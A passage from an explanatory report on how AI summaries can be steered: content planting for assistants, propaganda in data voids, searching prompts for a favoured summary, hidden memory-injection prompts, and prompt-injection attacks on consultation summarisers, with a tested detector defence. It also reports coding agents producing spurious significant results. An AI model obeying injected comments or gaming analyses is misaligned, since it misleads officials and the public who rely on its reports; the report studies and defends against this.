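| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The 52% rate doesn't show that the placements worked, even though it seems high for lesser-known brands. Some clients also have genuine reviews, and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without a campaign. If the placements were responsible, one might expect clients that published more to appear in more answers. Tang and colleagues found no such relationship among the 14 clients, or in a separate test of 40 clients with widely varying numbers of placements, where the correlation was almost zero.

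The assistants that cited the network more also did not always name clients more often. Wenxin cited the network far more than any other assistant in the table, but four others named clients more often. ChatGPT named them in 43% of answers but cited no pages that the researchers could trace to the network. This comparison is only suggestive, because the citations and the naming rates come from different questions.

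These results don't prove that the placements are useless. A few articles might be enough to get a brand mentioned, with the next thousand adding nothing, or the brands that AI answers tend to ignore might buy the most articles. In the first round, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, compared with 15% otherwise. This gap could mean that the pages influenced the answers, but a popular brand would also tend to appear in both.

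The category mattered much more than the volume. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Tang and colleagues can't explain the difference.

The results varied widely between two further questions. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network. But when they asked whether a stock-advice client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it. Some of the tests used old models, including 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so current models may respond differently.

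### State-linked planting

Governments can use the same methods. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner paramilitary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Miller, Perry and Devine (2026), in *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the British think tank Demos, tested how AI models handle the foundation's material. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

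Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the operation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The answers linked to the operation's content at 437 different web addresses, so a reader could easily have mistaken one source for many.

The five models included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which were not their developers' strongest, although Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes all five as frontier models. OpenAI told Euronews that it had since retired GPT-4.1 Mini and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

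flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post, objects that the questions were leading and that Demos did not show that Russia had deliberately rigged the websites for AI. Miller's evidence includes the finding that 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. That alone is weak evidence of intent, since websites are open to crawlers unless their owners restrict them. The Cipher Brief points to leaked documents about a Russian "Project 2026" as a sign that influence campaigns are turning from social media to the sources that AI systems read.

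Other audits found much smaller effects. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, several times each, in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the claims, and 8% contained links to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. Almost all of these links were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these gaps in coverage, or data voids, explain the links better than a successful campaign to manipulate the models does.

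The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can look for data voids or create them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these voids on purpose.

The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), also found low rates. Greene and Shapiro generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question was about one, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

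Rates are far higher in studies limited to data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, tested topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Repeating a claim can be harmless if the answer names the source and adds a warning. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in only 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third.

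One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim GDI treats as false. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's answer was different each of the eight times GDI asked, ranging from no evidence of a capture to a plain yes.

GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites then turned up in the search results for only 1 of 34 answers, down from 30, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not fall. The claims may also have reached the model through other websites, though the sample is small.

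These studies reached different results largely because they asked different questions. Someone who asks a general question about the war is unlikely to get Kremlin propaganda, but when someone asks about a rumour, the only sources may well be the people who started it. This can matter in an election, because an invented scandal is a data void until journalists have had time to investigate it. In October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

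### Google's and China's responses

When Germain contacted Google and OpenAI about his experiment, both said they knew about the problem and were working on it. In 2026, Google extended its spam policy to AI answers. But the spam is hard to recognise, because each article from the Chinese network reads like an ordinary buying guide, and most of the assistants, including Google's, reached the network mainly through copies on other websites.

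China treats undisclosed promotion as a consumer-protection problem. Its advertising law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, so an unlabelled placement can break the law even if it is entirely accurate. After the wristband broadcast in March 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. One of the regulator's bulletins described malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

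The network kept publishing after the broadcast, and the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall, but the articles changed. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its main example. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements with titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles built around a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%.

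The bicycle brand's campaign changed later and more abruptly. From March to August, 87 of its 118 articles were rankings. In the first days of September, around when the regulator issued its bulletin on GEO, 71 of 80 articles took other forms. Many of these warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained where the brand "really" stood. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the vendor was evading the regulator or the client had ordered something different.

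## How can someone search for the prompt that gives the summary they want?

Someone who plants text on the web can't be sure that a summariser will find or repeat it, but the organisation that runs the summariser writes the instructions and sees every output before its readers do. It can write 20 reasonable prompts, run them all on the same documents, score the summaries by how well they suit its interests, and publish the one that scores highest. It doesn't have to ask for a slant in any of the prompts. It might ask for the main points in order of importance in one, the range of views in another, and the issues that need a decision in a third. These are all sensible ways to summarise a consultation, but each may lead to a different opening sentence.

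A program can run the whole search. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* uses a similar loop to make summaries fairer. A model writes several summaries of a political perspective, and the program keeps the one that scores highest for covering the source's points and staying faithful to them. To turn this into a prompt search, an organisation would only have to vary the prompt and score the summaries for favourability instead.

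### The resemblance to p-hacking

Scientists have a similar problem with statistical tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant, so when there is no real effect, a single planned test gives a false positive about 5% of the time. P-hacking means analysing the same data in different ways, such as by excluding some participants or looking at a subgroup, until one analysis is significant, and then reporting only that one. If someone runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects are real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

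*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recounts the well-known case of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. The lab became famous for reporting, for example, that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators later found that it had often reanalysed its data and reported results selectively, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

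Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, apply the comparison to researchers who use LLMs to analyse data. They define prompt-hacking as strategically tweaking prompts to get desirable outputs, and argue that researchers may do it without realising. They also propose the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". In their view, LLMs are worse than misused statistics because a model has biases from its training, while a statistical test is neutral in itself. Their advice on using LLMs for most data analysis is "just don't do it". The paper explains why prompt-hacking is tempting, but it is an opinion paper without an experiment, so it doesn't measure how well prompt-hacking works.

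The comparison has a limit, because a false positive is an error that repeating the study with new data can expose, while a slanted summary can be accurate in every sentence, like the three summaries of the car-free street. Someone can also search for a prompt without feeling dishonest, as when an official thinks a summary "doesn't read right" and rewrites the prompt until it does.

### How much 20 tries can achieve

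Suppose the official in charge of the car-free street consultation wants to drop the plan and would like the summary to open with the traders' worries about deliveries. If one in ten reasonable prompts produces this opening, the chance that 20 independent tries all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The official therefore has about an 88% chance of finding a suitable prompt within 20 tries, and about a 52% chance within seven.

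The official may instead want the summary to be as unfavourable to the plan as possible. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures this, and the scores from different prompts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. The best of 20 independent scores would then average about 69, which is 1.9 standard deviations above the overall average. About 97% of summaries from such prompts would score lower than that. Further tries add less and less, and the best of 100 would average about 75.

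Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts written by one person for one model tend to have similar effects. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the average advantage of the best of 20 shrinks to:

$$1.87 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The chance of finding the wanted opening also falls. The figures below are based on the assumption that an opening appears whenever a normally distributed score is in its top 10%.

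| Correlation between prompts | Chance that at least one of 20 gives the wanted opening | Average advantage of the best of 20, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

With a correlation of 1, all 20 prompts give the same score, so the search is no better than a single try. A searcher can lower the correlation by varying the prompts more or switching models. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) compared two Claude models' summaries of the same debate by calculating how well the arguments in each summary supported a particular policy provision. The score was 0.89 for Haiku's summary, which reduced the whole opposition to one argument, and 0.54 for Sonnet's. The paper chose this provision because its scores varied most, so the gap is not typical, but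 a searcher would also look for the most extreme case.

### Evidence from labelling texts

The best evidence on searching through prompts comes from text annotation, in which a model assigns each text to a category, such as "supports" or "opposes". In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong scientific conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", even when it is unintentional.

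They collected 37 annotation tasks from earlier social science research and had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven plausible prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

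Even without a deliberate search, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. Someone who could choose among all the combinations could get a wrong conclusion far more often. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. When there was a real difference, a searcher could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%.

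These figures come from searches through about 100 combinations, including some with one-billion-parameter models that a critic might reject. With only the seven best models, a searcher could still produce a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a real difference for 68.1%. These seven models gave false positives in about 27% of individual tests, so 35 independent tries would almost always have produced at least one. A success rate of 69.7% corresponds to only about four independent tries, presumably because the models make similar mistakes and some hypotheses are much harder to get wrong than others.

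Baumann and colleagues also found that the type of prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could account for. This means that no type of prompt is reliably better or worse. Searching can still be worthwhile, because the searcher needs only one prompt that works on the texts in question.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) isolates the effect of the prompt. Three 7-billion-parameter models labelled 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neither. Human labellers marked 67.5% of the tweets as against. Kotte tried four prompts that a researcher might use in good faith: a plain instruction, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a labelling function, and one that allowed brief reasoning before the answer.

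| Prompt | Mistral | Qwen | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 43.9% | 43.9% | 27.9% |
| Safety and fairness | 37.1% | 46.1% | 25.0% |
| Labelling function | 38.2% | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Brief reasoning | 53.9% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

Changing only the prompt moved Mistral's estimate of the share of opponents from a clear minority of 37.1% to a majority of 53.9%. The other two models' estimates varied by just 5 to 6 percentage points, and none of their prompts produced a majority. A search can therefore find only results within a model's range, and even the highest estimate here was 13.6 points too low.

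The models in both experiments are old, and most of them are small. Current models probably make fewer labelling mistakes, so a searcher should have fewer wrong results to choose from.

### From labels to summaries

If a consultation tool first labels each comment as for or against and then reports the totals, the annotation results apply directly. Baumann and colleagues found the most errors where results were close to the threshold for significance, with false positives approaching 70% of tests. A claim that "most" people are in favour also depends on a threshold. If a prompt leads the model to count five hesitant supporters of the car-free street as undecided, support falls from 55 of the 100 comments to 50, and the claim is no longer true.

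When a model reads the comments and writes prose directly, there is no single correct output to count errors against, so the error rates don't carry over. But someone searching for a prompt has more ways to change the summary, since prompts can also affect its order, emphasis and wording. Better models won't necessarily remove this freedom, because it comes from the many acceptable ways to summarize a text rather than from mistakes.

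Direct tests on summaries mostly measure how much an instruction can change the output, not how well a search for prompts works. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The prompt told the model to write as a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one side, or gave it no role.

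An automatic measure detected little slant. It subtracted the share of unfavourable facts that a summary included from the share of favourable ones, so a score of 0 means balance. In criminal cases, summaries written in the role of defence attorney scored 0.012 or 0.041, depending on the evaluating model. Summaries written without a role scored 0.047 and 0.048, so the plain prompt favoured the defendant at least as much.

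People with legal training saw a much larger difference. They judged all of o1's defence attorney summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. They read only five criminal cases and agreed with one another only moderately. The defence attorney prompt also openly asked for arguments that would help the client, so a public body could hardly publish it as its neutral instruction. The experiment shows that a prompt can produce a slant that readers notice but counting facts does not reveal. It does not show that innocent-looking prompts can do the same.

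*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested simpler instructions on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Asking the models to focus on a particular topic had little effect. Asking for a positive or negative tone changed the tone of the summaries, more strongly in the two larger models, probably because larger models follow instructions better. If so, current models would be even easier to steer.

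Ordinary changes to a prompt may have a much smaller effect. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), different prompting methods changed the average overlap between summaries and their source abstracts only from 0.505 to 0.576. However, overlap doesn't measure slant, and an average over many documents is weak evidence of how far the most extreme of 20 prompts could slant the summary of one document.

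A searcher can also run the same prompt repeatedly, because the output may vary. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) studied this variation by having small models write 100 summaries of each document from a single prompt. Repetition may be a weak way to search, though, because Cho and colleagues found very little variation in bias when o1 wrote three summaries of each court decision in the same role.

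### Letting an agent do the search

Coding agents, LLMs that can write and run programs, could run this search without anyone writing the prompts by hand. In data analysis, current agents sometimes search for favourable results themselves. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data that contained no real effects and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a planned test would produce them by chance 5% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

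Other experiments show that the result depends on how one asks. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that telling AI analysts about a prior belief changed their conclusions only modestly, while explicitly encouraging them to search had a much larger effect. But in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to choose the defensible analysis closest to the hypothesis barely changed two agents' estimates. The share of estimates that were statistically significant in the expected direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

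The agents in these experiments searched through statistical analyses, not summaries. Searching through summaries would be easier in one respect, because the agent wouldn't need to reach a threshold such as p = 0.05.

### Why repeating the prompt doesn't expose the search

Suppose the council publishes the comments, the model and the exact prompt, and a journalist runs the prompt again. The journalist gets much the same summary, because the official chose a prompt that produces it, but doesn't see the evidence of the search, which is in the 19 summaries the official threw away. Thomas and colleagues make this point about LLM-based research, where a result can look reproducible even though the researcher selected it from many failures.

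Running the same prompt again could reveal something if the published summary won partly by luck, because new summaries should then be somewhat less favourable on average. But many models have a setting that removes most of the randomness, and a prompt that consistently slants summaries will keep doing so regardless of that setting.

The journalist could learn more by writing 20 other reasonable prompts and comparing their summaries with the published one. If the published summary were more favourable to the council's position than all 20, that would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because an honest council that had tried only one prompt would also have the most favourable summary about once in 21 times.

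When an agent did the searching, investigators can repeat the search. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data and check whether it chooses the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable. In one case, GPT-6 Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although the model had explicitly tried to restrain its search. Correcting for this tendency reduced false positives in the simulations to near 5%. The method assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results, so it wouldn't detect an official who rewrote the instructions by hand.

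### Reporting the results of every prompt

As a remedy, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report the results of every combination. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* also calls for disclosing the exact prompts.

Statisticians already have a format for this, the specification curve, which orders the results of many defensible analyses from lowest to highest. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) shows 960 combinations of analytical decisions for one study. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of the relationship between immigration and support for welfare. To cover a wide range, some agents played researchers who already believed one side, some played researchers who believed the other, and some were neutral.

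A council could do something similar by letting supporters and opponents of the car-free street write ten prompts each. It might then report that 14 of the 20 summaries opened with majority support and four with the traders' worries. Readers would see how much the summary depended on the prompt, but they would lose the convenience of a single summary.

Thomas and colleagues don't think this safeguard is enough. Whoever chooses the prompts can pick ones that give the wanted result, so agreement among them shows little about other prompts. Readers also have to trust that the list is complete. Having opponents write some of the prompts would help with the selection, but only if the organisation can't quietly drop the inconvenient ones.

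### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration is the usual defence against p-hacking. Researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to the results. This works less well when an LLM analyses existing texts, because a researcher can try hundreds of prompts in private and then preregister the one that gives the result they want.

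Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering a prompt for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher chooses the prompt using current models, then publishes it with all settings and a precise rule for which new models are eligible. The first eligible model released afterwards produces the official result. The researcher can't have tested the prompt on this model, and a prompt that gives the wanted result on one model often fails on the next.

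To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. A result counted as a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models.

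In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. The researchers also followed their own protocol by preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) counted as hacks when nobody had selected the combinations in advance. A hack that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, so searching in advance gained almost nothing. In the review task, the rates were 12% without selection and 26% with it, so searching would still have helped. The numbers are small, and with only 100 diary pairs, a result of 53% could easily be chance.

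Cleverer strategies helped the searcher a little. When the researchers simulated someone who always registered the most extreme prompt, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed. With models from a single company, at least half failed. The protocol also detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model would. Waiting for a better model would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one combination.

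A dishonest researcher could secretly register many prompts and later mention only the one that worked. Registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making every registration public after a time. The median wait for the next eligible model is about ten days. A bigger limitation is that Thomas and colleagues tested only two tasks, each with two possible answers. They did not test free-form writing, so nobody knows how often a slant found by prompt search would carry over to the next model's summary.

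In a public consultation, the council has a simpler option. It could publish its prompt and model on the first day, before any comments exist, as in ordinary preregistration. It could still practise on invented comments, but it couldn't tune the prompt to the real ones.

### Instructions the reader doesn't see

A prompt found by search can look harmless even when published. Other people who steer summaries rely on the reader never seeing the instruction, including outsiders such as the companies behind certain "Summarize with AI" buttons. A reader who clicks such a button on a website expects a summary of the page, but the link opens the reader's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. That prompt can also contain another request, such as to remember the company as a trusted source.

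In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in links seen in email traffic over 60 days. All the companies were real businesses, including health and financial services. The summary of the page may be fair, because the instruction is aimed at later answers. If the assistant stores the instruction, a future summary of several sources might give that company too much weight, even after the reader has forgotten clicking the link.

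Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred. Users can usually review their assistant's stored memories and delete suspicious ones. Respondents to a consultation can also hide instructions in their comments, a form of prompt injection.

Operators have more direct control because their system prompt applies to every user. The clearest documented case is Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump. People could recognize that instruction from its wording once the system prompt was published, but publication would not have revealed that someone had chosen a neutral-looking prompt from 20 candidates for its effect on the answers.

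An operator's views can also affect answers in ways that are harder to trace to an instruction. In July 2025, the AI researcher Simon Willison discovered that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). This alone doesn't prove that anyone instructed Grok to do so, since training can also produce such behaviour.

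The research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The researchers required a single name in the prompt and used developer access because the consumer apps refused to answer.

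Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some of the Grok queries. Operators add such instructions for many ordinary reasons, such as formatting and safety, so their presence is not evidence of political intent. The sources Grok found seem to have mattered a great deal, since without web access it refused to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases.

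## Can people who submit comments steer the summary of a public consultation?

Respondents to a public consultation can't choose the summariser's prompt, as the organiser can, but they write all the text it summarises. A consultation has to accept text from anyone, whereas a developer can try to keep strangers away from its fine-tuning data. US federal agencies must also take the comments into account when they write regulations, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

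Agencies have good reasons to use AI to read comments. Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking*, describe staff who struggle to find substantive points among masses of near-identical messages, and AI tools that already sort comments and flag duplicates. If an LLM also writes the summary, officials may read nothing else, a concern that the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, raised in 2023. The public may not object much. In an experiment with 250 participants, Andreu Perez and colleagues found that using AI to process comments made no difference to people's attitudes.

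### Flooding a consultation with comments

The best-known case of comment fraud predates today's LLMs. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments as it prepared to repeal net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from slowing down or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Large broadband companies had secretly paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments, and one college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

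Much of the mass commenting was easy to spot. Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of them. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. Three of these bursts contained versions of a message supporting net neutrality, so the suspicious activity wasn't all on one side.

One campaign did try to hide the repetition. In an analysis for HackerNoon (2017), Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that made almost the same case for repeal in different words, apparently because a program had swapped in synonyms. Software that looks for identical text would have missed them, but Kao found them by grouping the comments by meaning.

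Kao's figures also show that a summary can depend heavily on which comments are counted. About 8.6 million comments, or roughly 40%, supported repeal. When Kao removed duplicates and organised campaigns, fewer than 800,000 comments remained, and only three in a random sample of 1,000 clearly supported repeal. A summariser could therefore report that either a large minority or almost nobody supported repeal, without misstating any figure. Neither number measures public opinion well, because the first includes millions of fakes and the second leaves out everyone who sincerely signed a form letter.

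The Brennan Center argues that investigators uncovered the fraud only because so many of the comments were alike. An LLM can write a million comments that differ in argument, tone and wording. Officials probably can't pick them out by reading. In a 2020 experiment that the Brennan Center describes, researchers sent about 35,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. Humans wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a very early LLM, wrote the other half. Legislators replied to both kinds equally often on three issues, and replied to the AI-written ones slightly less often on three others, by 2% on average.

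In a more recent case, Southern California's air quality regulator was considering rules in June 2025 to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 of the comments opposing the plan came from CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company, Canary Media reports, and a spokesperson for the regulator called the number of comments unusually high.

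The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the decision, which is possible given the narrow margin but hard to prove. It is also unclear how many of the emails expressed the views of real residents. The emails could have had this effect without an AI summary, since a full inbox can impress board members directly. But a summariser that accurately counted the emails would have turned them into a neutral-sounding statement about what the public thinks.

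### One comment that gives orders

A prompt injection might need only one comment, whereas flooding takes thousands. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on consensus statements, which are short LLM-written texts meant to express a group's common view.

The opinions came from an experiment that Tessler and colleagues ran in the UK in 2023. Groups of about five people wrote down their views on policy questions such as the minimum wage or climate change, and an LLM turned these into statements. Gudiño and colleagues took the 301 questions that began with "Should" and tested attacks on 62 of them. In each test, they replaced one person's opinion with an inserted text.

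Some of these texts told the model to abandon its task. Others falsely claimed the statement was finished, then set a new task. The texts pushed for or against the policy in five styles: emotional appeals, false authority, misleading statistics, direct orders, and claims that agreement was impossible. There were up to 80 variants for each set of opinions. A human reader would find most of them odd, but the researchers were testing a system in which no human reads the comments first.

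To measure the damage, the researchers had a small classifier label each opinion as agreeing with the policy (+1), disagreeing (−1) or ambiguous (0). The average of these labels is the group's net position:

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of opinions and $v_i$ is the label of opinion $i$. A group with one supporter, three opponents and one undecided member has a net position of −0.4. The classifier also labelled the consensus statements. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's original statement matched the human majority, then calculated the agreement rate, the share of statements that kept the same label after the attack.

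All three small models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and the Swiss model Apertus 8B) were vulnerable, especially when supporters and opponents were evenly balanced. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, although the results for each style varied widely. This suggests that the manipulation worked more because the models failed to distinguish instructions from comments than because the comments were persuasive. Statements on education and the environment were easier to manipulate than those on taxes and public spending.

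The researchers also compared each question with the parties' 2024 manifestos. They found that attacks were more successful when they pushed towards the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than towards those of the "pro-independence left", which includes the Scottish National Party and the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The reason is unclear. The parties take sides on different questions, so the difference may come from the topics rather than from political bias in the models.

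*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the same lead researcher, extends the test to seven models, including Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS 20B. It reports the misalignment rate, which is the share of statements whose label changed. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into supportive statements. Attacks against a policy had less effect, turning 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposing statements. In every model, ambiguous statements changed more often than clear ones.

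These rates probably overstate the effect of the inserted text. Each attack also removed a genuine opinion from a group of only five. If two people support a plan and two oppose it, replacing one opponent with any supporter makes the split three to one, and a good summariser should then change its statement. The researchers had also selected the cases that the model got right the first time. A model that identifies the majority correctly only some of the time may get such a case wrong on the next run without any attack.

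It is also uncertain how the attack would work in a large consultation. If a model treats the inserted text as another opinion, the text counts as one of the 100 comments on the car-free street, and would have almost no weight among 20,000. If the model treats it as an instruction, the number of other comments may matter much less. Experiments with groups of three to six people can't distinguish between these possibilities.

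### A defence that counts

The thesis also tests a three-layer defence, using Llama 3.1 8B. First, a second model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, checks each comment for injected instructions and replaces suspicious ones with a note that the opinion has been deleted. It caught 99.3% of the inserted texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions. Next, software converts each remaining opinion into a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a few bullet points with the person's reasons, so the summariser never sees the original wording. Finally, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the wanted behaviour, trains the summariser to list everyone's position and work out the majority before it writes the statement.

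| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |
| Detector, structured opinions and a calculator instead of training | 29.6% |

The detector removed almost every attack, yet nearly half of the statements still changed, even though the researchers recalculated the majority without the deleted person. Much of the instability must therefore have had other causes. The most likely is poor counting, since Gudiño-Rosero reports that the untrained models were bad at the arithmetic needed to find a majority. This would also explain why giving the model a calculator helped so much. A council that used a stronger model, or counted the positions with ordinary software, might avoid many of these errors.

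Even without an attack, the defence changed the label of the model's statement in about 15% of cases. Some of these changes may be corrections, but others could distort what people said. The LLM that writes the bullet points may also misstate or slant someone's reasons. With the full defence, 27% to 29% of opposing statements still became ambiguous under attack.

Gudiño-Rosero also warns that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks. Once a detector is public, attackers can study it and write texts that it misses, so a 99.3% detection rate against 40 known texts is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who adapts. The tests left out attacks written in code-like text that humans can't read. One suggestion for limiting the damage is to write statements for small local groups first and then combine them, so that a successful injection directly affects only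 one group's statement.

### Views that get lost without an attack

AI summaries represent some respondents less well than others even when nobody tampers with the comments. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeliberationBank, a dataset of opinions and people's ratings of AI summaries of them. They collected opinions from 3,000 people in the US, 300 for each of ten questions on topics such as tariffs, refugees and tipping. Five LLMs then summarised different-sized sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one of the questions and rated a summary for how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

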